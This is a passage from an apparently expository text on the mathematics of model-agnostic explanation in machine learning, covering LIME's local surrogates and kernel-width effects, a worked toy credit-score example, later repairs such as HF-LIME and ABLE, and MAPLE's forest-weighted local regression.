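# Mathematical foundations of model-agnostic explanation

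## What it means to explain a prediction without opening the model

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes a description of a case, such as a patient's record or a loan application, and returns a prediction. Many accurate models, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, contain too many numbers for anyone to work out from them why an input led to a particular output. Explainable machine learning is the field that tries to explain these predictions. Model-agnostic explanation is the part of the field that relies only on feeding inputs to the model and recording the outputs, so it can treat any model in the same way. The two dominant approaches are to fit a simple model near the input in question, as LIME does, and to divide the prediction among the parts of the input, most often with Shapley values, a rule from game theory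 for sharing a joint gain.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for explanations to a mismatch between what developers measure and what users need. Developers score a model by its accuracy on examples held back from training, but a hospital or an employer also cares about legality, ethics and how the model will behave once conditions change. High accuracy can also hide a fault. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, cites a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and held-back data. A model that relied on this number would pass the accuracy test but fail on new patients. An explanation that listed the number among the reasons for a prediction would expose the problem.

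### Models, inputs and queries

The model is a function f, and its input is x = (x₁, …, x_d). Each entry of x is a feature, such as an applicant's income, the number of missed payments, or the presence of a word in a text. The output f(x) is a single number. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, f(x) is the probability or score of one chosen class, and Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately. Many explanations also need a reference input to compare the prediction against. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices, including a row of zeros and the average of the data.

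A query consists of choosing an input z and reading off f(z). A black-box model is one that the explainer uses only through queries. The term describes the explainer's access, not how complicated f is, so even a two-line formula is a black box to someone who can use it only through a web form. The explainer can also query unrealistic inputs. For example, f will return a score for an eighteen-year-old with thirty years of employment. An input unlike any that the data would produce is called an off-manifold input.

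Explanations of this kind are post-hoc, meaning they come after training and don't change the model. *ReasonX* (2026) contrasts them with models that are explainable by design. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that a post-hoc explanation comes from the explanation method, not the model itself, so it may misrepresent what the model computes. In the strict sense, a model-agnostic method only needs to query the model. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term more loosely, applying it to integrated gradients, which works on any network but needs the network's derivatives.

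*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes an explanation mathematically as a rule that takes a function f, a probability distribution over inputs and a point x, and returns a short list of numbers. The generalisation error of f and measures of its fairness also have this form. On this view, an explanation summarises a model roughly as a median summarises a set of incomes, and someone still has to show what question the numbers can be used to answer.

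Mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, requires opening the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as the analysis of internal representations and mechanisms, and distinguishes it from input attribution, which identifies the inputs that matter. Bordt and colleagues add that mechanistic researchers usually look for whatever summary gives insight into one particular function, while a post-hoc method applies one fixed summary to every function.

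### Local, global and example-based explanations

If a lender's model rejects a loan application, the applicant, the lender's compliance officer and a data scientist might each ask why and expect a different kind of answer. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) sorts explanations by the question each answers.

A local explanation describes how one applicant's score would change if the application changed slightly, and it may not hold for other applicants. It can be a set of weights, such as the points added for each extra thousand pounds of income and subtracted for each missed payment. It can also be a counterfactual, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have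 received it on £45,000. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) obtains such statements for off-the-shelf credit models only by changing their inputs and observing their outputs.

A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all applicants, or over a well-defined group of them, usually as rules such as "the model refuses everyone below a certain income". An example-based explanation identifies past applicants in the training data who most resemble the current one, or whose records most influenced the prediction, so it requires the training data as well as the model. Some versions also require access to the model's internals. Lipton describes one that finds similar cases by comparing activity in a neural network's hidden layers, which can't be done through queries alone.

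Local and global explanations can disagree about the same feature without either being wrong. For example, a lender's model might refuse everyone earning under £40,000 and disregard income above that line. For an applicant earning £30,000, a small change in income makes no difference, so an explanation that considers only small changes will give income a weight of zero, even though income is the only reason for the refusal. The rule "refuse anyone earning under £40,000" describes the model's behaviour correctly. Plumb and colleagues conclude more generally that local explanations suit smooth effects and rules suit jumps, and that most real datasets contain both.

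### What counts as interpretable

A person has to be able to use an explanation, whatever form it takes. Plumb and colleagues call a function interpretable if it is "human simulatable", a definition they take from Lipton. A person must be able to carry out all of the function's calculations in reasonable time and describe in words what each one means. A weighted sum of four familiar quantities meets both conditions. A sum of four hundred fails the first, and a sum of four unlabelled machine-made quantities fails the second. Lipton had treated the two conditions separately, as simulatability and decomposability. In post-hoc explanation, only the explanation has to meet them, however complex the model is.

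The definition does not count any class of model as interpretable by default. Lipton argued that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Interpretability also depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues expect machine-learning practitioners to understand small probabilistic networks and lay people to prefer a few weighted features.

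In the NIPS reviews of *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018), one reviewer thought the definition too narrow because it concerns whether a person can perform and describe a calculation, and leaves out the ability to make inferences or predictions as a sign of understanding. The objection has force, since a reader can work through a four-term sum perfectly and still be wrong about the model if the sum approximates it badly. Someone may also predict a model's decisions well without being able to reproduce any of its steps.

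Researchers now mostly use "simulatability" to mean how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports tests of five explanation methods with human subjects, on text and on tables. Subjects' predictions clearly improved only when they used LIME on tables, or when they used a method based on prototype cases to predict the effect of a changed input. Subjects' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them.

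Language models are cheaper test subjects than people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that they can score well without the explanation. The explained model had got half of the test items wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they reproduced at least 40 per cent of the model's errors with no information about the model. Adding explanations changed the scores little. When the researchers hid the class names, the top-scoring "explanation" only revealed which hidden label stood for which class. Predicting the model is probably the better test of understanding, but a high score is evidence for an explanation only if the same subject does worse without it.

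### The model, the data and the world

A person who asks why the model refused an applicant may want to know how the model behaves, what patterns the lender's records contain, or what causes people to default. Many misreadings of explanations come from confusing these questions.

Lipton recounts a case, from work by Caruana and colleagues, in which a pattern was true of the model and the data but misleading about the effect of asthma. A model that predicted death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Adding asthma to a record lowered the model's output, and asthmatic patients in the records had in fact died less often. They had died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that read the pattern as a fact about asthma and gave these patients less care would have taken away the treatment that had protected them.

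The relationships in a model can differ from those in the data even without a hidden cause. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a model on twenty noise features unrelated to the quantity it was meant to predict. Because there was little training data, the model fitted chance patterns, and its outputs varied with the features. A faithful account of the model therefore has to list these features as influential, even though a faithful account of the data would list none.

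Of the three questions, the one about the model is the easiest to settle. Plumb and colleagues point out that a local explanation does make a causal claim, but only about the model's response. The explainer can test that claim with a controlled experiment on f, changing an input and observing the output. Nobody can run the same experiment on borrowers. Lipton notes that people can improve a credit rating by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which lowers their debt ratio but doesn't change their ability to repay.

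A model can fit the data well and still misrepresent what causes the outcome. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome and five features, only two of which caused it. A linear model explained 94 per cent of the variation but gave all five features weights of nearly equal size. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) sets out conditions under which the effect of changing a model's input matches a causal effect, and warns of the risk when relevant variables are unobserved. Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on who needs it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that an applicant refused by a bank needs the truth about that bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for genes that govern a drug's effect is less interested in any one fitted model than in associations in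 the data that could be tested further.

### A running example

A very small model is enough to show how these difficulties arise. Let

f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂,

with a third feature, x₃, that the formula does not use. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where f equals 5, and the reference input is (0, 0, 0), where f equals 0. In the data each feature is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The second feature is independent of the others, and x₃ always equals x₁.

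We can read f as a toy credit score. A regular wage (x₁) adds three points, and savings (x₂) add two more, but only for applicants who also have a wage. The third feature records whether the applicant has a payroll account, which in this population is true of all wage-earners and no one else. The formula is simple enough to work out by hand, so anyone can check an explanation against what f actually computes.

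| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | f(x) | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | none |

How much the wage, x₁, contributed to the score of 5 depends on how we measure it. Setting x₁ to 0 and leaving the other inputs unchanged lowers the score from 5 to 0, which suggests a contribution of 5. Starting from the reference input and adding only the wage raises the score from 0 to 3, which suggests a contribution of 3. Both figures are correct. They differ by the 2 points that come from the term 2x₁x₂, which is an interaction, the part of a prediction that features produce only in combination.

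The same 2 points make it hard to list contributions that add up. Removing x₁ from the full input lowers the score by 5 and removing x₂ lowers it by 2, which totals 7, more than the 5 points to be explained. Adding x₁ alone to the reference input raises the score by 3 and adding x₂ alone raises it by 0, which totals only 3. A list that sums to exactly 5 has to split the interaction between wage and savings somehow, and querying f cannot settle how, because f does not determine a right split. The total to be explained also depends on the choice of reference. If the reference is the average score in the data, which is 2, only 3 points need explaining. Bordt and colleagues argue that "important" is an everyday word with many possible formal versions, and that attribution methods cannot all be formalising the same idea, since they give very different answers.

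Changing x₃ never changes the score, so judged by queries alone, this feature contributed nothing. But someone who knew only that an applicant had a payroll account could infer that the applicant had a wage and therefore scored 3 or 5 rather than 0. Queries can also involve inputs that don't occur in the data. Setting x₁ to 0 while leaving x₃ at 1 gives (0, 1, 1), an applicant with a payroll account but no wage, a combination the lender has never seen. The formula is still guaranteed to give a sensible score here, but a trained model might not do so for inputs far from its training data.

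*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the dispute over features like x₃ the "indirect influence" debate, and finds serious drawbacks on both sides. The right choice may depend on the purpose of the explanation. Suppose x₃ recorded a characteristic that the law forbids lenders to consider. An engineer checking the code would want its contribution to be zero, since the formula doesn't use it. A regulator might not, because, as Chen and colleagues observe, a model can depend implicitly, through correlated features, on a sensitive one that its designers deliberately left out.

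## Fitting a simple model around one input: LIME

Querying the model doesn't determine how to divide the 2 interaction points in the running example between wage and savings. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides them by fitting a weighted sum to the model's outputs at inputs near the one being explained. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. A simple model fitted this way is called a local surrogate, and its coefficients depend on which inputs count as near.

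### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues first rewrite the input x as a list x′ of components that are each on or off. For text, the components are words. For a table, a component can record whether a feature stays close to its value in x. The surrogate works on this list, while the model still receives inputs in its own format. The algorithm then has four steps.

1. Switch off a random selection of components. The result is a mask z′, a row of ones and zeros.
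2. Turn the mask back into an ordinary input z and query the model for f(z).
3. Give the sample a weight π_x(z), which is larger the closer z is to x.
4. After N samples, fit a linear function g of the masks to the recorded outputs, using only a few components, and report its coefficients.

Stated as an optimisation problem, the explanation is the function g, from a class G of simple functions, that minimises

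L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here D is a distance between inputs, and the kernel is the function that turns distance into weight. Its width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance: a sample at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at 2σ about 0.02. An input's influence on the fit depends on both its weight and how often the algorithm draws it, so the neighbourhood on which LIME fits is the sampling distribution multiplied by the kernel.

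The penalty Ω is zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K components exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate them by choosing K components with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refitting those by ordinary least squares. The running time depends on N and the time one query takes, not on the size of the dataset. On a 2016 laptop, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds.

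Ribeiro and colleagues also name two limits. First, the on/off components may be unable to express what the model does. For example, switching off patches of an image can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Second, f may be so nonlinear near x that no short weighted sum approximates it well. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the samples and showing it to the user along with the coefficients.

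### The running example

To explain f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1, 1), we switch features off by setting them to 0. The three features give eight masks, and a mask with k features off gets weight qᵏ, where q lies between 0 and 1. At q = 1 all eight masks count equally. As q shrinks, a larger share of the weight falls on the full input and its closest neighbours.

Because these weights multiply across features, they act like a probability distribution in which each feature is on, independently of the others, with probability p = 1/(1 + q). The interaction then splits up as

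2z₁z₂ = 2pz₁ + 2pz₂ − 2p² + 2(z₁ − p)(z₂ − p).

The last term averages zero and has no correlation with any single feature, so a weighted sum can't capture any of it. Least squares drops it and returns

g(z) = (3 + 2p)z₁ + 2pz₂ − 2p².

| q | Wage | Savings | Payroll account | g at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 4.78 |
| 0.1 | 4.82 | 1.82 | 0 | 4.98 |
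| towards 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

A wage adds 3 points for an applicant without savings and 5 for one with savings. The wage coefficient is an average of those two figures, weighted according to q. With a very narrow kernel, nearly every relevant comparison is with an applicant who has savings, so the coefficients approach 5 and 2, the drops from removing each feature on its own. Without a kernel, the two cases count equally and the wage coefficient is 4.

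Each of these rows is the exact answer to a different question about f, because the kernel width is part of the question. The number of samples only affects how accurately the answer is estimated, so the user can raise it until the estimate settles. An explanation that leaves out the width is therefore incomplete.

q = 1 is the only value at which the coefficients add up to the 5 points to be explained. Weighting the same masks by the Shapley kernel instead gives the right total for every model. The payroll account's coefficient is zero at every width. LIME switches the account on and off independently of the wage, so at q = 1 half the total weight is on off-manifold inputs.

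### Numerical features and default settings

An income has no natural "off" value, so the public LIME software cuts each numerical feature into bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure, which divides each feature at its quartiles so that each of the four bins holds a quarter of the data. For each feature of each sample, the software picks a bin at random and draws a value inside it from a truncated normal distribution. The model receives these values, but the surrogate receives only a 1 for each feature that landed in the same bin as x and a 0 otherwise. Each coefficient therefore applies to a statement such as "income is between £30,000 and £45,000", and it compares that range with the other ranges rather than giving a slope within it.

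The default weight is exp(−k/2σ²), where k is the number of features for which the sample falls in a different bin from x. Each such feature multiplies the weight by q = exp(−1/2σ²), as in the running example. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d features. At that width, a sample that shares no bin with x still has a weight of 0.51, however many features there are. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give the default as ¾√d, which would make that weight 0.41, and they argue that such a large width isn't truly local. With either width, the running example gives about (4.1, 1.1, 0), close to the row with no kernel.

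Two applicants who fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. An applicant just across a bin edge may get quite a different one.

### What LIME returns for a linear model

If f is already a weighted sum, we know what a good explanation should contain, which makes linear models a useful test. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the answer for a simplified tabular LIME. Its samples come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s in every direction, its kernel exp(−D²/2σ²) uses the ordinary distance between z and x, and it has no complexity penalty. For f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d + b, the coefficient of feature j settles, as samples accumulate, at

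β_j = −a_jθ_j / (α_j(1 − α_j)).

To read this formula, multiply the sampling distribution by the kernel. The product is again a normal distribution, centred between μ and x. The share of it that falls in x's bin is α_j, and θ_j is its variance times the difference between its density at the upper and lower edges of the bin. The formula then rearranges into something simpler:

β_j = a_j × (average of feature j inside the bin − average outside it).

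The proof treats LIME as weighted least squares, whose solution is (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWy for a matrix of masks Z, weights W and model outputs y. As the number of samples n grows, ZᵀWZ/n approaches a fixed average matrix. Because LIME samples the features independently, this matrix has a regular pattern that let Garreau and von Luxburg invert it by hand.

Each coefficient is proportional to a_j, the partial derivative of f, so a feature that f ignores gets zero. But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. In a test with f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight unused features, at width 1, the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. The explanation makes the first feature look nearly three times as strong as the second, although the model relies equally on both.

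The constant can also be zero. This happens when the combined distribution is centred exactly on the middle of the bin, so that the averages inside and outside are equal. If the bin runs from l to u, the width at which it happens satisfies

σ² = s²(2x_j − l − u) / (l + u − 2μ_j).

The right-hand side is positive only if the middle of the bin lies between the data's mean and x_j, so only some inputs are at risk. In the same test, changing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation and kept the first.

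Taking more samples doesn't make the surrogate accurate at x. For a linear f, the surrogate's value at x converges to f evaluated at the average feature values in the bins containing x, and these averages rarely equal x's own values. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the error at x generally stays above zero, even though a weighted sum of the original features would reproduce f perfectly.

In the default software, coefficients do not vanish at certain kernel widths as they did above. The kernel there depends only on the number of mismatched bins, and Garreau and von Luxburg find that for a linear f the width cancels out. The coefficient is a_j times the gap between the average in x's bin and the mean of the averages in the other bins. Likewise, in the running example, the 3 in 3 + 2p doesn't change with q, and only the interaction's share does. The number of bins can still push a feature's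 coefficient close to zero. With data spread evenly between −10 and 10 and an input near the centre, four bins gave clearly nonzero coefficients, but five bins gave values near zero for all ten features because the outer bins balanced around the middle one.

### Models with interactions and steps

The second analysis also covers any bounded f, and the width matters again for non-linear models. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a smooth regression model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign. A user would conclude at one width that the feature raised the prediction, and at another that it lowered it. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, partly because the coefficients are erratic at small ones, but large widths also make the explanation less local.

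The theorem guarantees the formulas only when the number of samples is very large, more than 10¹⁶ for ten features and four bins. The formulas are still a good guide in practice, since simulations with 5,000 samples or fewer matched them closely.

LIME makes a more misleading error on decision trees. A tree cuts the input space into boxes and gives each box a constant output. Suppose age and income are each divided into four bins, and a model gives a score of 1 to applicants in one particular age bin and one particular income bin, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant of the right age whose income is far too low would score 0 at any age. But with a very wide kernel, LIME compares the average score in the applicant's age bin, 1/4, with the average in the other age bins, 0, and gives age a coefficient of +0.25. A narrower kernel shrinks this coefficient towards zero.

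Garreau and von Luxburg derive this effect for tree models in general. They also reproduce it on a tree fitted to a single bump, where inputs far from the bump but aligned with it along one axis received large coefficients for that axis. They expect the effect to fade with many features, because an input then rarely lines up with a given box in most directions. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, observed a related failure on a model that switches between two formulas depending on the sign of one feature. LIME gave a non-zero score to a feature that appears only in the formula not in use.

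### Evidence from fitted models

Amoukou and Brunel also measured the effect of the width, using a credit dataset of 1,000 people and 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80 per cent of the records and explained its predictions on the rest at two widths, the median distance between records and half that distance. One coefficient in five changed sign between the two widths. Some of these changes may be noise around coefficients close to zero, because the comparison did not include repeated runs at a single width to show how often signs change by chance.

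Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows why changes in a LIME explanation should be compared with the variation between reruns. Patel trained a random forest on US census records to predict high income, then explained its predictions for 120 people, running LIME five times on each with 5,000 samples per run. Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using six banding schemes. Under only two of the six did the age coefficient change more than it did between reruns. Rerunning LIME also changed its ranking of the features more than the banding did.

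In the same study, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values. However, KernelSHAP evaluated the model on 60,000 inputs (1,500 feature subsets with 40 background records each), while LIME used only 5,000. LIME can be stable in some settings. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 100 images, with the division into patches held fixed. The rankings of the top ten patches agreed well across runs, scoring 0.889 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

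Sampling noise is the easier problem to fix, because it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. A user can reduce it as far as necessary by making more queries, but more queries would not remove a sign change caused by the kernel width.

### Repairs

Many fixes to LIME change how it draws samples. Suppose there are 20 on/off features and the user wants a narrow neighbourhood, with q = 0.1. If LIME switches each feature off with probability one half, only about one mask in 5,000 has two or fewer features off, so a standard run contains about one sample that close to the input. Switching each feature off with probability q/(1 + q), about 0.09, targets the same neighbourhood without a kernel, and the typical mask has only one or two features off. As *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) explains in its review of the variants, GLIME takes this approach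 by building the weights into the sampling. DLIME avoids random draws by using clustering to select neighbours from the training data. MAPLE also uses training data, weighting the points with an ensemble of trees.

HF-LIME, the method of Shrestha and colleagues, changes both the samples and the surrogate. It picks a random direction from x and then a distance drawn according to the kernel, so that all the samples are local. To these it fits a spline, a sum of hinge functions that can bend where a straight line can't. They compared it with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling but keeps a linear surrogate, on five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. The score was the root mean squared gap between surrogate and model on 50,000 fresh samples. These are the results for a random forest on the credit data, which has 15 features:

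| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 |
| 2.9 (default) | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| 4.0 | 0.445 | 0.140 | 0.091 |

Across all settings, HF-LIME's error was 64.8 per cent below LIME's and 32 per cent below LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47 per cent below LIME's, so most of the improvement over LIME came from the sampling. LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME in some settings. For a neural network on the breast cancer data at the default width, LEMON's error was 0.228, compared with 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.985 for LIME.

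The test favours the two newer methods because the fresh samples came from the distribution used to fit them. LIME draws its samples from the range of the data, so at large widths it is tested on inputs that it rarely sampled, which counts against it. The spline is also harder to read. Shrestha and colleagues consider it about as interpretable as a linear model, but a reader has to follow hinges and possibly interactions, whereas LIME gives one coefficient per feature.

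Another repair forces the surrogate to agree with the model at x. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, impose this condition and also limit the number of features. Their neighbourhood shrinks the weight by a constant factor for each changed feature, as q does. They find that LIME systematically misses f(x), and that because it doesn't have to match f(x), it sometimes has a lower average error over the neighbourhood than their own methods. In the running example with q = 1, LIME's surrogate gives 4.5 where the model gives 5. Forcing the fit through 5 changes the coefficients from (4, 1, 0) to (4.25, 1.25, 0.25), so the payroll account, which f never uses, gets a nonzero weight. Allowing only two features removes that weight and gives (4.33, 1.33, 0).

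Khadka and colleagues move the neighbourhood from x to the model's decision boundary. Their method, ABLE, starts from points around x and nudges each one until the model's decision flips, then nudges it back until the original decision returns. This gives pairs of points just on either side of the boundary, and ABLE fits its linear model to them. Across 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, it had the highest fidelity in 16 and ranked best for stability in 12, with ties in 4. Some of its variants use the network's gradients to find the flips, so they are not strictly model-agnostic.

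ABLE also measures something different from LIME. When the lender with the £40,000 threshold refuses an applicant on £30,000, LIME with a narrow kernel gives income a coefficient of zero. ABLE would fit its model at the threshold and show income to be decisive, which is what an applicant hoping to change the decision needs to know.

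## Choosing the neighbourhood with a tree ensemble: MAPLE

LIME users must choose a distance between inputs and a kernel width, and the coefficients depend on both. MAPLE (Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations), by Plumb and colleagues, takes the neighbourhood from a random forest instead. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each grown with some randomness, that predicts by averaging the trees' outputs. MAPLE treats two inputs as close if they often land in the same leaf, the box at the end of a tree's branch. Trees split where the output changes, so a £5,000 gap in income separates two applicants only where it affects the score. A neighbourhood that depends on the outputs in this way is called supervised.

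MAPLE combines two earlier methods. SILO gives each training point a weight, and DStump ranks the features. MAPLE then fits a weighted linear regression using the highest-ranked features.

### Weights from shared leaves

*Supervised Neighborhoods for Distributed Nonparametric Regression* (Bloniarz, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2016) introduced SILO to make predictions, not explanations. Local methods that use ordinary distance can work poorly when there are many features, because features with no effect on the output still increase the distance between points. Forest weights largely avoid this problem because the trees seldom split on those features.

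Let the training points be t₁, …, t_n and let the forest have K trees. For tree k, let c_k(t_i, x) be 1 if t_i and x share a leaf and 0 otherwise, and let num_k(x) be the number of training points in x's leaf. The weight of t_i is

w(t_i, x) = (1/K) Σ_k c_k(t_i, x) / num_k(x).

Each tree divides a total weight of 1 equally among the training points in x's leaf, and the forest averages these weights across trees. The averaged weights therefore sum to 1 and form a probability distribution over the training points, which Plumb and colleagues call the local training distribution.

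Suppose there are two trees, and we want to explain the score of an applicant who earns £20,000. The applicant shares a leaf with points 1 and 2 in the first tree, and with points 2, 3 and 4 in the second.

| Point | Income | Model's output | Share in tree 1 | Share in tree 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10,000 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | £20,000 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 3 | £30,000 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
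| 4 | £40,000 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

An ordinary forest predicts the weighted average of the outputs, which is 2.25. That is too high because these neighbours' weighted average income is £22,500 and the applicant earns less. SILO uses the same weights to fit a line. Here the line passes through all four points, so it predicts the correct value, 2. Its slope, one point for each extra £10,000, can serve as an explanation.

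With several features, the coefficients are

β_x = (XᵀW_xX)⁻¹XᵀW_x y,

where X is the table of training points with a column of ones for the constant term, W_x holds the weights and y the outputs. LIME solves the same kind of equation, but with random masks where SILO has real data.

Bloniarz and colleagues proved that SILO is consistent, meaning its predictions approach the true function as the data grow. According to *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025), the proof covers continuous functions and requires that the leaves shrink and that the trees choose their splits on a separate sample. MAPLE uses the same training points for the forest and the regression, so the proof does not directly apply to it. *Local Linear Forests* (2018) also uses forest weights for local regression, with a ridge penalty to discourage large coefficients.

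### Scoring features at the root

DStump ranks features by looking only at the first split of each tree, at its root. If tree k first splits on feature split_k, and that split reduces the variance of the outputs by r_k, then feature j has the score

s_j = Σ_k r_k, summed over the trees with split_k = j.

In the running example, the four kinds of applicant have outputs 0, 0, 3 and 5, with a variance of 4.5. Splitting on either the wage or the payroll account gives the groups (0, 0) and (3, 5), whose variances average 0.5, a reduction of 4. Splitting on savings gives (0, 3) and (0, 5), whose variances average 4.25, a reduction of 0.25. DStump therefore ranks the payroll account, which f never uses, above savings, which f uses.

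Kazemitabar, Amini and colleagues analysed how much data this kind of score needs in *Variable Importance Using Decision Trees*. Suppose s of p independent features matter, each about equally, and the outcome is a noisy weighted sum of them. Then on the order of s² log p data points are enough for DStump to identify the right features with high probability. The Lasso needs only about s log p, but it assumes the effects are linear. DStump's guarantee extends to sums of one curve per feature, under some conditions on the curves' shape. The proof assumes that each tree splits at the feature's median, whereas an ordinary forest uses the split that reduces the variance most. *Optimal Sparse Recovery with Decision Stumps* (2023) considers both rules.

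DStump is weaker when features interact, because each root split uses only one feature. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two coin-flip features is on, and 0 otherwise. Splitting on either feature leaves an average of 1/2 on both sides, so neither split reduces the variance and both features score zero, although together they determine the output. In simulations with 200 features and 1,024 data points, Kazemitabar and colleagues found that a score based on every split in the trees recovered more of the relevant features than DStump when the outcome included interactions.

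### The local regression

MAPLE keeps the d features with the highest scores, out of p in the data, and adds a constant term. With Z_d for the training table cut down to those columns, the coefficients are

β_{x,d} = (Z_dᵀW_xZ_d)⁻¹Z_dᵀW_x y.

To choose d, Plumb and colleagues measure MAPLE's accuracy on held-back validation data for every d from 1 to p and keep the best. Because the features are ranked, there are only p candidate sets to try instead of 2ᵖ. MAPLE then uses the same d features for every input, and only the weights and coefficients change. A feature that matters to a small group of applicants may therefore be missing even from their explanations. But the single list is easy to inspect, and a patient identification number near the top would reveal the kind of leak that Ribeiro and colleagues described.

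In the running example, suppose MAPLE explains the applicant (1, 1, 1) using a forest of three trees that each split once, on a different feature. The trees that split on the wage and on the payroll account group this applicant with (1, 0, 1). The tree that splits on savings groups it with (0, 1, 0). If each kind of applicant is equally common, the weights are 1/2 for (1, 1, 1), 1/3 for (1, 0, 1) and 1/6 for (0, 1, 0). With only the two highest-ranked features, the wage and the payroll account, MAPLE predicts 4.2 instead of 5. With all three features, it predicts every score in the data exactly, so validation selects d = 3.

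The fitted function has a coefficient of 2 for savings and a constant term of −2. The coefficients for the wage and the payroll account add up to 5, but the data cannot determine each one's share because the two features never differ. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) describes MAPLE's regression as ridge regression. A small ridge penalty would make each of these two coefficients about 2.5. LIME with a very narrow kernel gives (5, 2, 0). It can separate the two features because it queries applicants who have one without the other. MAPLE uses no off-manifold inputs, so it cannot detect that f does not depend on the payroll account.

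MAPLE has no kernel width, but leaf size has a similar effect. If the trees split until the leaves containing (1, 1, 1) contain no other points, only identical applicants get any weight, so there is no slope to estimate.

### One algorithm, two uses

Plumb and colleagues' MAPLE is a predictive model when it is trained on the true outcomes. The same algorithm explains another model f when it is trained on the outputs of f instead.

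When MAPLE is used as a predictor, each prediction comes from a linear function whose readable coefficients serve as the explanation. The function fitted for an input x always agrees with MAPLE at x, but it may not agree at a neighbouring input, where MAPLE calculates new weights and fits a different function. Explanations therefore need testing even when MAPLE is explaining its own predictions.

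To explain another model, MAPLE queries it once at each of the n training points and reuses the outputs for every later explanation, whereas LIME makes thousands of new queries each time. But MAPLE needs a dataset that represents the inputs it will explain. Whether MAPLE is explaining another model or making its own predictions, the training points with the largest weights also provide an example-based explanation.

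### Neighbourhood fidelity

Evaluations of local explanations had usually checked whether the surrogate g_x, fitted to explain x, matches the model at x itself:

E_x[loss(g_x(x), f(x))].

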